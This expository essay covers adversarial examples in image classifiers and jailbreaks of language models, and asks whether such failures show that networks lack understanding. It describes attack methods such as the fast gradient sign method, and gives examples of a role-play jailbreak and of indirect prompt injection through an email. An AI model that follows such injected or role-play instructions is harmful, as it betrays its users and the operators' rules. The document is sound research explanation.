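# Adversarial vulnerability as an argument that neural networks do not understand

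## What adversarial examples and jailbreaks are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer, although the change should not affect the right one. Most well-known cases are photographs. An attacker alters the pixels too slightly for a person to notice, and a network that had recognised the animal in the picture now names a different one. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) called such inputs "optical illusions for machines". The nearest equivalent for a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do something its training or rules should make it refuse. Both failures occur in models that otherwise perform well, and many people infer that these models do not understand what they process.

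The weakness is older than today's networks. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces the research back to 1988 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and by 2004 two groups had found adversarial examples for the simple classifiers inside spam filters. In 2013 two teams independently worked out how to compute the changes that cause errors in neural networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues described their method in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (posted online in 2017). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described theirs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and coined the term "adversarial examples".

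### The formal definition

To an image classifier, a photograph is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours comes to 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function f that takes such a list, x, and returns one label from a fixed set. Suppose f(x) is correct. An adversarial example is then a second image x + δ for which

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

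Here δ is the perturbation, a list of 150,528 mostly tiny numbers that the attacker adds to the original image. The norm ‖δ‖ measures its size as a single number, often the largest change to any one pixel value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker is allowed.

The definition works only if the correct label stays the same everywhere within the budget. With a large enough ε, an attacker could replace a panda with a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. The assumption is safe for very small ε. An ordinary digital image stores brightness in 256 steps and discards anything finer, so a classifier has no good reason to react to a difference smaller than one step.

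An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a label l that the attacker chose beforehand, so that f(x + δ) = l. Szegedy and colleagues ran targeted attacks by searching for the smallest perturbation that would produce the chosen label while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimisation routine. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found an adversarial version that was hard to tell from the original. In one set of randomly chosen pictures, every image was labelled correctly before the attack and labelled "ostrich" after it.

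The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then added a pattern that changed the pixel values by at most 0.007, about one brightness step. The new picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, much higher than its confidence in the correct label. When GoogLeNet received the added pattern alone, its top label was "nematode", at 8.2%.

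### Why tiny changes add up

How can a change of one brightness step do this? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with the simplest classifier there is, a linear model. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

A high score means one label and a low score the other. An attacker who knows the weights can raise the score by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

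ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

which equals ε × m × n if m is the average size of a weight. Take 150,528 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and ε = 0.01. Each pixel contributes only 0.0001, but the sum is about 15. In logistic regression, a common linear model that turns scores into probabilities, a shift of 15 can carry the model from 0.06% confidence in a label to 99.94%.

In this calculation, the shift in the output grows with the size of the image even though the budget stays the same. The shift is large because the changes are coordinated. If the attacker flipped a coin for each pixel instead, their effects would mostly cancel, and with weights all of size 0.01 the typical shift would be about 0.04, nearly 400 times smaller. This is why a model can cope well with random noise and still fail badly under attack. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people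 could hardly read them, a classifier still got about half right. Distortions roughly a sixteenth as large, computed for the particular model, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues found an equally stark effect in a real linear model, a logistic regression trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, whose error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under attack. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the altered ones easily.

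Deep networks are not linear. The authors' hypothesis was that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, since designers favour nearly linear components because they are easier to train. The attack that follows from this is the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

J is the loss, which measures how wrong the network is on image x with true label y, and θ stands for the network's parameters. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss. The method uses only the sign of the gradient, shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. One such step made a digit-recognition network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

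The method works, but the explanation behind it may not be right for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's central assumption, that an image and its adversarial version lie in a region where the network behaves as a single linear function, and found that they did not. The network was less linear along the direction of attack than along random directions. The calculation above is exact for linear models and shows that having many inputs is enough to make a model vulnerable, but it is at best a partial explanation for the networks people use.

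### Access, transfer and adversarial training

The fast gradient sign method needs white-box access, meaning the attacker can read the model's parameters and so compute the gradient. With black-box access, which is more realistic, the attacker sees only the model's answers. Even then, according to NIST, recent methods can fool a classifier with fairly few queries, typically under a thousand.

Another route is transfer, in which an attack built on one model also works against another model (or a person). An attacker can train a substitute to imitate the target's answers, attack the substitute with full access, and send the results to the target. The philosopher Cameron Buckner recounts in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that researchers had expected attacks to work only on the model they were built on, and were surprised when other models were fooled too and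 even gave the same wrong labels. One later explanation is that different networks pick up the same real patterns, which people cannot see.

In early tests, though, adversarial examples often failed to transfer from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues split a set of digit images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on one half caused an error rate of only 5.9% in a network trained on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than 50%, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the new size caused only 2.7%.

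The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. In tests by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving errors of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the test. The adversarially trained model's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. NIST also lists reduced accuracy as one of the method's limitations.

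### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Text has no obvious ε, because a word can't be changed by one brightness step and swapping a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. As with images, though, an adversarial change to text must leave the right response the same. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as "a failure of invariance", in which the user's intent is unchanged but the new surface form moves the model away from refusing.

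Suppose a library runs an assistant with a rule against revealing how mystery novels end. A reader asks who the murderer is, and the assistant declines. The reader then makes the same request as part of a game of make-believe, and the assistant names the murderer. This is a jailbreak. Unlike in the panda case, the answer is true, and the assistant's error was to give it.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. The attacker puts instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the morning's emails, one of which contains a hidden line asking for a pancake recipe, and get a summary that ends with a pancake recipe. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and attributes it to language models receiving data and instructions through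 one channel. The format of the input doesn't distinguish the user's request from text the model is only meant to read.

Most chatbot users have black-box access, but some companies publish their models' parameters, and attacks built on those open models can transfer to closed ones. Developers use a form of adversarial training in which they write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them.

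### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which can be the share of attempts that work or the share of targets for which at least one attempt works. For example, a tester might try ten times to get the library assistant to reveal the ending of each of 50 novels. If 25 of the 500 attempts work, the success rate is 5% by attempt. If those 25 successes cover 20 of the novels, it is 40% by target.

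A high published success rate for a jailbreak can reflect the number of attempts as much as the ingenuity of the attack. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study that reported 89% success for one attack and 31% for a rival on the same model. The higher figure counted a target as reached if any of 392 sampled answers succeeded, while the lower one allowed a single answer. An attack with a 1% chance per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. The researchers also gave a Llama 2 model harmful requests with no jailbreak, asking each one 50 times with the randomness of the answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, although the two studies judged success with different software.

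A fairer design tests a model on the same requests with and without an attack. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, did this with 264 requests and eight open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download. They allowed one message per attempt and used only known types of attack. On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% with one. The effect varied, and three of the five larger systems gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. These three may be robust, may have failed to interpret the altered requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it contains.

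The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) collected developers' own figures on prompt injection, a term it uses broadly for inputs meant to get around a model's safeguards. The figures covered major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Success rates had fallen slightly over time, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

### What "understanding" means in this debate

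People who argue about these failures use the word "understanding" in at least three senses, and an attack that is evidence against understanding in one sense may not be evidence against it in the others.

Sometimes they mean having a concept that carries over to new cases. A child who knows what a panda is can recognise one in a cartoon, in fog or from behind. A classifier that correctly labels photographs it has never seen has at least some of this ability. The gibbon answer is odd because the concept, if the network has one, failed on a picture that a person would not count as a new case.

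Others use "understanding" to mean a grasp of how things depend on one another. Someone who understands a kettle can work out what would happen if it held half as much water or stood on top of a mountain. For pictures, this would mean keeping track of which changes would turn the animal shown into a different one, such as a different skull, and which would not, such as a one-step change in brightness.

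With language models, "understanding" often means grasping what someone is asking and why a rule exists. An assistant that understood in this sense would see that the request inside the game is the same as the earlier one, and that the rule is there for readers who have not finished the book. The assistant knew the plot, since it named the right murderer, but that knowledge is not enough for this kind of understanding. The panda case has no bearing on understanding in this sense, because an image classifier receives no requests and has no rules to follow.

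## The view that being fooled this easily shows a lack of understanding

On this view, understanding something should protect against certain mistakes. A person who knows what a panda is will not call it a gibbon because every pixel has changed by one brightness step. If a network makes this mistake, its earlier correct answers probably did not come from knowledge of pandas. Researchers have argued this way since the early papers on adversarial examples, first about image classifiers and now about language models, though they differ over how much the failures prove.

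### The Potemkin village and the barrier of meaning

In the paper that introduced the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that their results suggested classifiers with excellent test scores were not learning "the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". They said the algorithms had instead built "a Potemkin village", a reference to the façades that, according to legend, Prince Grigory Potemkin put up to impress Catherine the Great. Testing a classifier on ordinary photographs is like viewing the village from the road, where a façade looks like a house. Testing it on an adversarial example, an image that would almost never occur naturally, is like leaving the road to check whether the house is real.

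They saw the flaw as an opportunity for repair rather than a permanent defect. They called the criticism of deep networks "somewhat misguided" because a deep network can at least represent a function that resists attack, even if standard training does not reward it for doing so. They concluded that success on test data does not imply that models "truly understand the tasks we have asked them to perform", which is a weaker claim than saying that the models do not understand them.

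François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, took a firmer position. In *The limitations of deep learning*, a May 2017 post on The Keras Blog, he used the panda example to argue that deep learning models did not have "any understanding of their input, at least not in any human sense". He said that a network learns a smooth geometric mapping from training inputs to training labels. This mapping works close to the training examples but soon breaks down away from them, whereas people can think about things they have never encountered, such as a horse wearing jeans. He also argued that human understanding rests on bodily experience, which networks don't have.

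If the point about bodies is right, even a network that nobody could fool would lack human understanding, so the panda only illustrates a conclusion reached on other grounds. The point about generalisation does depend on failures, and it led Chollet to predict that deep learning could not program, or do anything else that requires reasoning, however much data it had. His example was turning a written product description into working code. Language models now do this routinely, so deep learning generalises much further than he expected, but the panda error still needs explaining.

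The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) discussed adversarial examples alongside everyday AI errors in *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, which The New York Times first ran in November 2018. Her phone had transcribed "bareheaded man" as "bear headed man", and Google Translate had mistaken a pig's pen for a writing pen. Researchers had found that pasting a small elephant into a picture of a living room made vision programs mislabel other objects in it. She concluded that these programs "do not—in any humanlike way—understand the inputs they process", and that this lack of understanding leaves them open to attack.

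Mitchell claims that a lack of understanding causes the vulnerability. If so, engineers should not be able to remove the vulnerability without supplying some understanding, a consequence that does not follow from Chollet's point about bodies. Mitchell had treated this as an open question a month earlier, at a workshop she co-organised at the Santa Fe Institute. The thirty participants were asked whether a lack of understanding makes networks susceptible to adversarial examples, and whether a defence is possible without humanlike understanding. In her report on the discussions, *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, Mitchell (2020) wrote only that the lack of understanding "may underlie" the unreliability of AI systems. She added that the participants shared this intuition but that the word "understanding" was ill-defined.

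### Why these errors seem worse than ordinary ones

Most of a classifier's mistakes can be explained by a difficult image, such as a dark photograph or an animal half hidden behind a tree. Adversarial examples rule out this explanation because the network labelled the original image correctly, and the attacker then changed only things that have no bearing on the answer. The change can even be visible. Buckner recounts a case in which leading face-recognition software took a 40-year-old man in specially patterned glasses for the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. Anyone who knows what faces are can see that the glasses are irrelevant to who the man is.

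Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial version of every image they tried. If only a few images had adversarial versions, these might be gaps in an otherwise sound grasp of the subject, like words a fluent speaker has never learned. On the Potemkin reading, failures this widespread are expected because the network has no understanding behind any of its correct answers.

The networks also give wrong answers with high confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues fed random static to a network trained on handwritten digits and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 50%. The network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A person shown static might guess if pressed, but would know it was a guess. The researchers also tested a radial basis function network, an older design that responds strongly only near examples it has learned. The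 attack still fooled it on 55.4% of digits, but its confidence dropped sharply when it was wrong, and it made no errors on the static. A network can therefore have appropriately low confidence, although networks of this kind generalise poorly.

Finally, attacks often transfer between separately trained networks, so they are hard to blame on the quirks of one model. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the pooled answers of twelve networks, the error rate was still 91.1%. They also gave images built to fool a deep network to a much simpler classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with about 11% if the simpler classifier had chosen a wrong digit at random. This suggests a general fault in what such systems learn. Transfer is the weakest support for the view, though, because the networks may instead share real patterns that people cannot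 see.

### The argument in three steps

The philosophers Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) give the clearest statement of this reasoning in *Deflating Deflationism*, though they are critics of it. They call it the "Robustness Strategy" and introduce it with a student who does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests. The tutor concludes that he has learned arithmetic, but the student then does no better than chance on tests set by other instructors. The tutor starts looking for other explanations of the good marks. Perhaps the student cheated, or the tutor reused old questions and the student memorised the answers.

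Applied to a model, the argument runs:

1. If the model has a certain capability, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capability is enough.
2. The model fails on some task of that type.
3. We should therefore be less confident that the model has the capability, because the capability is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

The last step of the argument is that the gibbon answer should change how we explain the thousands of photographs that the network labelled correctly. Similarly, one failed test does not prove that the student can't add, but it leads the tutor to reinterpret the earlier marks, because memorisation explains both sets of results better than knowledge does.

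How far confidence should fall depends on how likely the failure would be if the capability were there. Suppose the tutor begins 90% sure that the student understands arithmetic. A student who understands it would do this badly on an outside test 1% of the time, say, and one who had memorised answers would do so 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the tutor's confidence should fall to

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 10%.

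Suppose the other instructors set their tests in Roman numerals, so that even a student who understands arithmetic would fail 40% of the time. The same calculation gives 82%, and the tutor should hardly change his mind. Much of the dispute over adversarial examples is about which of these two cases the panda resembles. Proponents of the view think a system that understood pandas would almost never make this error, while opponents think it still could, because of how it takes in images or how much help the attacker had.

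Grzankowski and colleagues accept that the strategy can be informative but deny that it is conclusive on its own. One difficulty they raise is how finely to define the capability. If it is "recognising pandas in ordinary photographs", an adversarial image is not a task of the relevant type, and step 2 fails. If it is "knowing what a panda is", the image does count, but anyone making the argument must then explain why that knowledge should include resistance to image changes that pandas never cause.

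### Language models that explain what they cannot apply

The student's good marks came from questions he had seen before. Language models raise a harder version of the problem, because they can also explain the subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a correct explanation from a model means what it would mean from a person. They used ordinary questions rather than attacks, but they drew the same inference as Goodfellow and colleagues, and their title alludes to the same legendary villages.

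Their starting point is that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a well-chosen question will reveal it. Formally, an interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 or 0 to every relevant statement or example x, depending on whether x is valid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone S is a minimal set of items for which

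if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets the keystone right must have understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it gets the keystone right but f ≠ f\*. If models can do this, their scores on exams written for people are not evidence of understanding.

The researchers used a correct definition as the keystone. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined by judging whether an example was genuine, producing a new example, or editing one so that it did or did not qualify. The "potemkin rate", the rate of failure after a correct definition, was 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The first figure is scaled so that guessing would score 1,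 which means the models misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write a rhyming line for it, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme.

This might mean the models had a slightly wrong but consistent idea of each concept. To check, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example and then asked them, in a fresh conversation, which it was. Overall, the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. In a further automated test, a model that had answered a benchmark question correctly wrote five related questions and answered them, making some answers wrong on purpose. It then graded its answers, and the grades were wrong about 31% of the time. The researchers report this as a potemkin rate of at least 0.62, on the same scale where 1 means guessing.

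These numbers show a real gap between explaining and applying, but they are weaker evidence about understanding than the name implies. The study had no formal human comparison, and the researchers relied on examples of errors that they judged no person who understood the concept would make. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objected that a correct definition is a poor keystone even for people, because students memorise definitions all the time. The researchers had partly anticipated this by running a version in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly to pass the keystone, but its later answers improved only modestly. The two self-checks also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least consistent in the first and had the best score in the second, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did well in the first and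 worst of all in the second. If both tests measured how well a model grasps concepts, they should agree better than this. The seven models in the main test date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), describes the same gap in chess. ChatGPT correctly told him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a game with one of his readers. Marcus argues that language models lack a world model, a stable internal record of things and their properties that the system updates as events happen. In his view, this also explains jailbreaks, because a language model that cannot connect the words of its rules to a model of biology, or of the conversation it is in, cannot apply those rules reliably.

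Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who work on computer security, draw a related conclusion from prompt injection in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security, 2026). A drive-through worker who hears a customer order a burger and ask for the contents of the cash drawer will not hand over the money. The worker considers who is asking and what is normal in the job, and stops to think when something seems off. Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models reduce all of this to similarities between pieces of text.

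### Three conclusions of different strength

People who say that such failures show a lack of understanding may mean that the system understands nothing, that it does not understand as people do, or that its understanding is unreliable. Each conclusion requires different premises.

| Conclusion | What it requires besides the failures | Who has drawn it |
|---|---|---|
| No understanding | A system that understood would not have failed, and something other than understanding explains its successes | Marcus (2025), in *New Ways to Corrupt LLMs*; Mancoridis and colleagues, for particular concepts |
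| No humanlike understanding | People do not fail in comparable ways under comparable conditions, or human understanding requires a body | Chollet on The Keras Blog; Mitchell in 2018 |
| No reliable understanding | The system will meet attackers or unusual inputs when people use it | Marcus in June 2025; Schneier and Raghavan on Schneier on Security |

Marcus's conclusions vary. In June 2025 he wrote that systems without robust world models should "never be fully trusted", which is a claim about reliability. That December he made a stronger claim, describing language models as "statistics without comprehension". His evidence included a model that, after further training on outdated names for birds, began to answer as if it were the 19th century. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus return to the weaker claim about reliability in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026),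 where they call current systems "brittle, sensitive to prompt framing" and inconsistent outside curated tests.

The conclusion that neural networks have no understanding at all is the hardest to support with failures alone. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), distinguish accounts on which understanding consists in what a system can do from accounts on which it consists in what the system has inside. On the first kind of account, a network that labels nearly all ordinary photographs correctly but fails under attack has some of the relevant ability, so it is natural to say that it partly understands. On the second, failures are only indirect evidence of what is inside, which researchers can also examine directly. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that the findings from such research make the view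 that these models merely imitate "increasingly untenable". Anyone who still holds that networks understand nothing also has to explain their successes without appealing to understanding, which is harder now that those successes include working software than when they were labels on photographs.

The middle conclusion depends on a comparison with people that its supporters mostly assumed. Mitchell wrote that the alterations do not affect people, but nobody can read a person's parameters and compute the most damaging image for that person, so people and networks were never tested equally. Chollet's premise about bodies does not depend on this comparison. The philosopher Cheryl Chen holds a similar view of language models. She said in Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not. In the same article,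 Keyon Vafa, who co-wrote the Potemkin study, said there was "definitely no consensus" on what it would mean for a machine to understand.

The claim about reliability does not depend on a theory of understanding, and the attack success rates come close to establishing it for systems that attackers can reach. The claim could be true even if the system understands a good deal. Schneier and Raghavan say that scientists do not know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them. They advise training the drive-through's ordering system narrowly on the language of food orders and having it pass anything else to a manager, which would be sensible in either case.

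## The view that networks use real patterns people cannot see

Developers usually train a classifier only to give the right label, so it can learn any pattern that helps. If photographs of cats share a pattern too faint for people to see, the network can use it just as it uses ears and whiskers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary photographs contain many such patterns and that adversarial attacks work by altering them. On this account, the attacker who made the network label the panda a "gibbon" added a pattern that real photographs of gibbons tend to share, and the network's correct answers also depend partly on such patterns.

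### Useful features and robust features

Suppose a classifier has only two labels, y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs. A feature f is any function that takes an image and returns a number, such as a measure of how pointed the ears are. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

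E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

E stands for the average over images and their labels. A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every image:

E[min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature passes the first test, but the attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero.

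For example, suppose that certain scattered pixels are on average 0.004 brighter than normal in photographs of cats and 0.004 darker in photographs of dogs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If individual photographs differ from these averages by only about 0.0008, the brightness of those pixels is an almost perfect guide to the animal, with a usefulness of 0.98. But an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.008, about two brightness steps, can make every cat score like a typical dog and vice versa, which lowers the usefulness to −0.98. Ear shape might have a usefulness of only 0.8, since some dogs have pointed ears. But if the same attacker can shift the ear score by at most 0.1, the usefulness of ear shape falls only to 0.7.

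Standard training takes account only of accuracy on ordinary images, so it favours the pixels over the ears. Adversarial training favours the ears because it penalises errors on attacked images, where the pixels are misleading. This would explain why adversarial training often reduces accuracy on ordinary images, since the network gives up evidence that is useful when the image has not been altered.

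### Removing the hidden patterns

Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter out fragile features, because nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and measured perturbations by the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A perturbation of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each pixel value by a little over two brightness steps.

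A network computes its answer from a list of numbers in the layer just before its output, and the researchers treated these numbers as the features the network uses. For each training photograph, say of a cat, they picked another photograph at random, perhaps of a ship. They adjusted the ship's pixels in 1,000 small steps until the adversarially trained network's list for the altered image nearly matched its list for the cat, and labelled the result "cat". The new image should contain the features this network uses for cats. Anything else in it comes from the ship, which they picked at random, so these leftovers are unrelated to the label.

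They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way, without attacks, and tested it on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the filter.

| How the network was trained | Accuracy on ordinary images | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
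| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard training, images rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard training, images rebuilt with a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The third row shows that changing only the training images can make a network much harder to fool, so some of the vulnerability must come from the data. The new network was still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, so the filter either lost something or let some fragile features through.

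The control images mostly looked like the random photographs they started from, so a person would have seen, for example, a ship labelled "cat". A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other main experiment tested whether a network could learn to classify ordinary photographs from the hidden patterns alone. Ilyas and colleagues took each training photograph, chose a target class at random, and perturbed the image within a budget of 0.5 until a standard network gave the target label. They then replaced the true label with the target, so a photograph that still looked like a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63.3% right, where guessing would get 10%. On a version of the larger ImageNet collection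 with nine broad animal classes, the figure was 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

This design has a loophole. A small perturbation towards "cat" might make a dog very slightly more cat-like in ways that people could in principle see, and a network might learn from many such traces. Gabriel Goh showed in a reply to the paper that this happens to a small extent.

A stricter version removes this loophole by shifting every class to the next one on the list, so that all birds are labeled "cat" and all cats are labeled "deer". The visible features are now consistently tied to a wrong label, so a network that learned from them would call a real bird a cat and score close to zero on the correct labels. The new network instead scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, its answers matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time. When the researchers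 made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, the result reversed, and the new network's answers matched the correct labels 5.8% of the time and the shifted labels 65.5% of the time.

So a network can learn to recognise cats from a training set in which no picture labelled "cat" looks like a cat to a person. Only the perturbations in those pictures could have taught it. If they had merely exploited accidental flaws in the first network, the second would have learned about those flaws and been no better at recognising real cats. The result also held on new photographs that other researchers had collected for the same ten classes, where the strict version scored 44%.

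Networks trained on similar photographs may find the same hidden patterns, which would also explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the shifted-label images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The online journal Distill published a set of replies in August 2019. In one of them, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that an attacker can also fool a network without using any pattern that helps with real photographs. He trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and searched for perturbations that made the target network give a chosen wrong label while the other ten kept giving the right one. The new attack fooled the target in about 99% of cases, almost as often as the standard method. But it hardly ever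 fooled a freshly trained network, and when Nakkiran used it to repeat the shifted-label experiment, the new network learned almost nothing about the correct labels.

| Attack and budget | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy on correct labels after training | Accuracy on shifted labels after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, up to 8 brightness steps per pixel | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
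| Standard, ε = 2.5 on the squared-change measure | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same budget | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The rows for the standard attack largely confirm the original finding. However, under the per-pixel budget, the new network learned more from the visible features than from the hidden ones. Ilyas and colleagues had found a clear difference in the opposite direction, so which features a network learns more from seems to depend on the kind and size of the perturbation.

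Nakkiran also built a task with no hidden patterns. Each image is all black or all white, apart from slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the images have the wrong label. A simple rule could classify them correctly even if an attacker moved every pixel almost halfway from black to white. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes about ninety times smaller than the simple rule can withstand then flipped the network's answer on nearly every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the data, and it became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels.

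Engstrom, Ilyas and the rest of the original team accepted in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They said they had never meant to claim that hidden patterns are the only cause, or that the data are solely responsible. They did claim that fixing bugs such as memorisation will not remove the vulnerability, because standard attacks also exploit predictive features. They added that Nakkiran's result supports their explanation of transfer, since the perturbations from which a new network learned nothing were also the ones that failed to transfer. This is a fair reply, but it means that a successful attack does not by itself show which kind of weakness it exploits.

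In another reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned what the shifted-label experiment had measured. He trained a network on unaltered images that all had wrong labels, and it too did well on the normal test set. He concluded that learning from adversarial examples is a special case of learning from a model's errors. The wrong labels come from a model that has already learned the task, so they can pass on some of what it learned. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that something like this happens, but argued that there must be useful features for the labels to pass on. They gave the example of a model that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labels a horse in a field "frog". A second model trained on that label may also learn to associate green with frogs, and will then classify many real frogs correctly.

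### Features stored in overlapping directions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that the weakness comes instead from how a network stores its features, which may all be sensible. Networks often represent a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity, and a layer of n numbers has room for only n directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more than n features if the directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Many image networks can hardly avoid this. For example, ResNet-18, a common design, computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 numbers.

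Overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, a network that tries to read feature j gets

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ).

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is zero for directions at right angles and grows as they overlap. In an ordinary photograph most features are absent, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can slightly activate many of them at once. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the reading for "cat", although the picture has become no more cat-like. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear model, with features in place of pixels.

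Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in small networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 units and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when each one is rarer in the data, so the researchers could adjust the overlap by changing how often features appeared. Vulnerability rose with overlap, apart from a dip where the features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the overlap, and average interference was about half that in a standard network.

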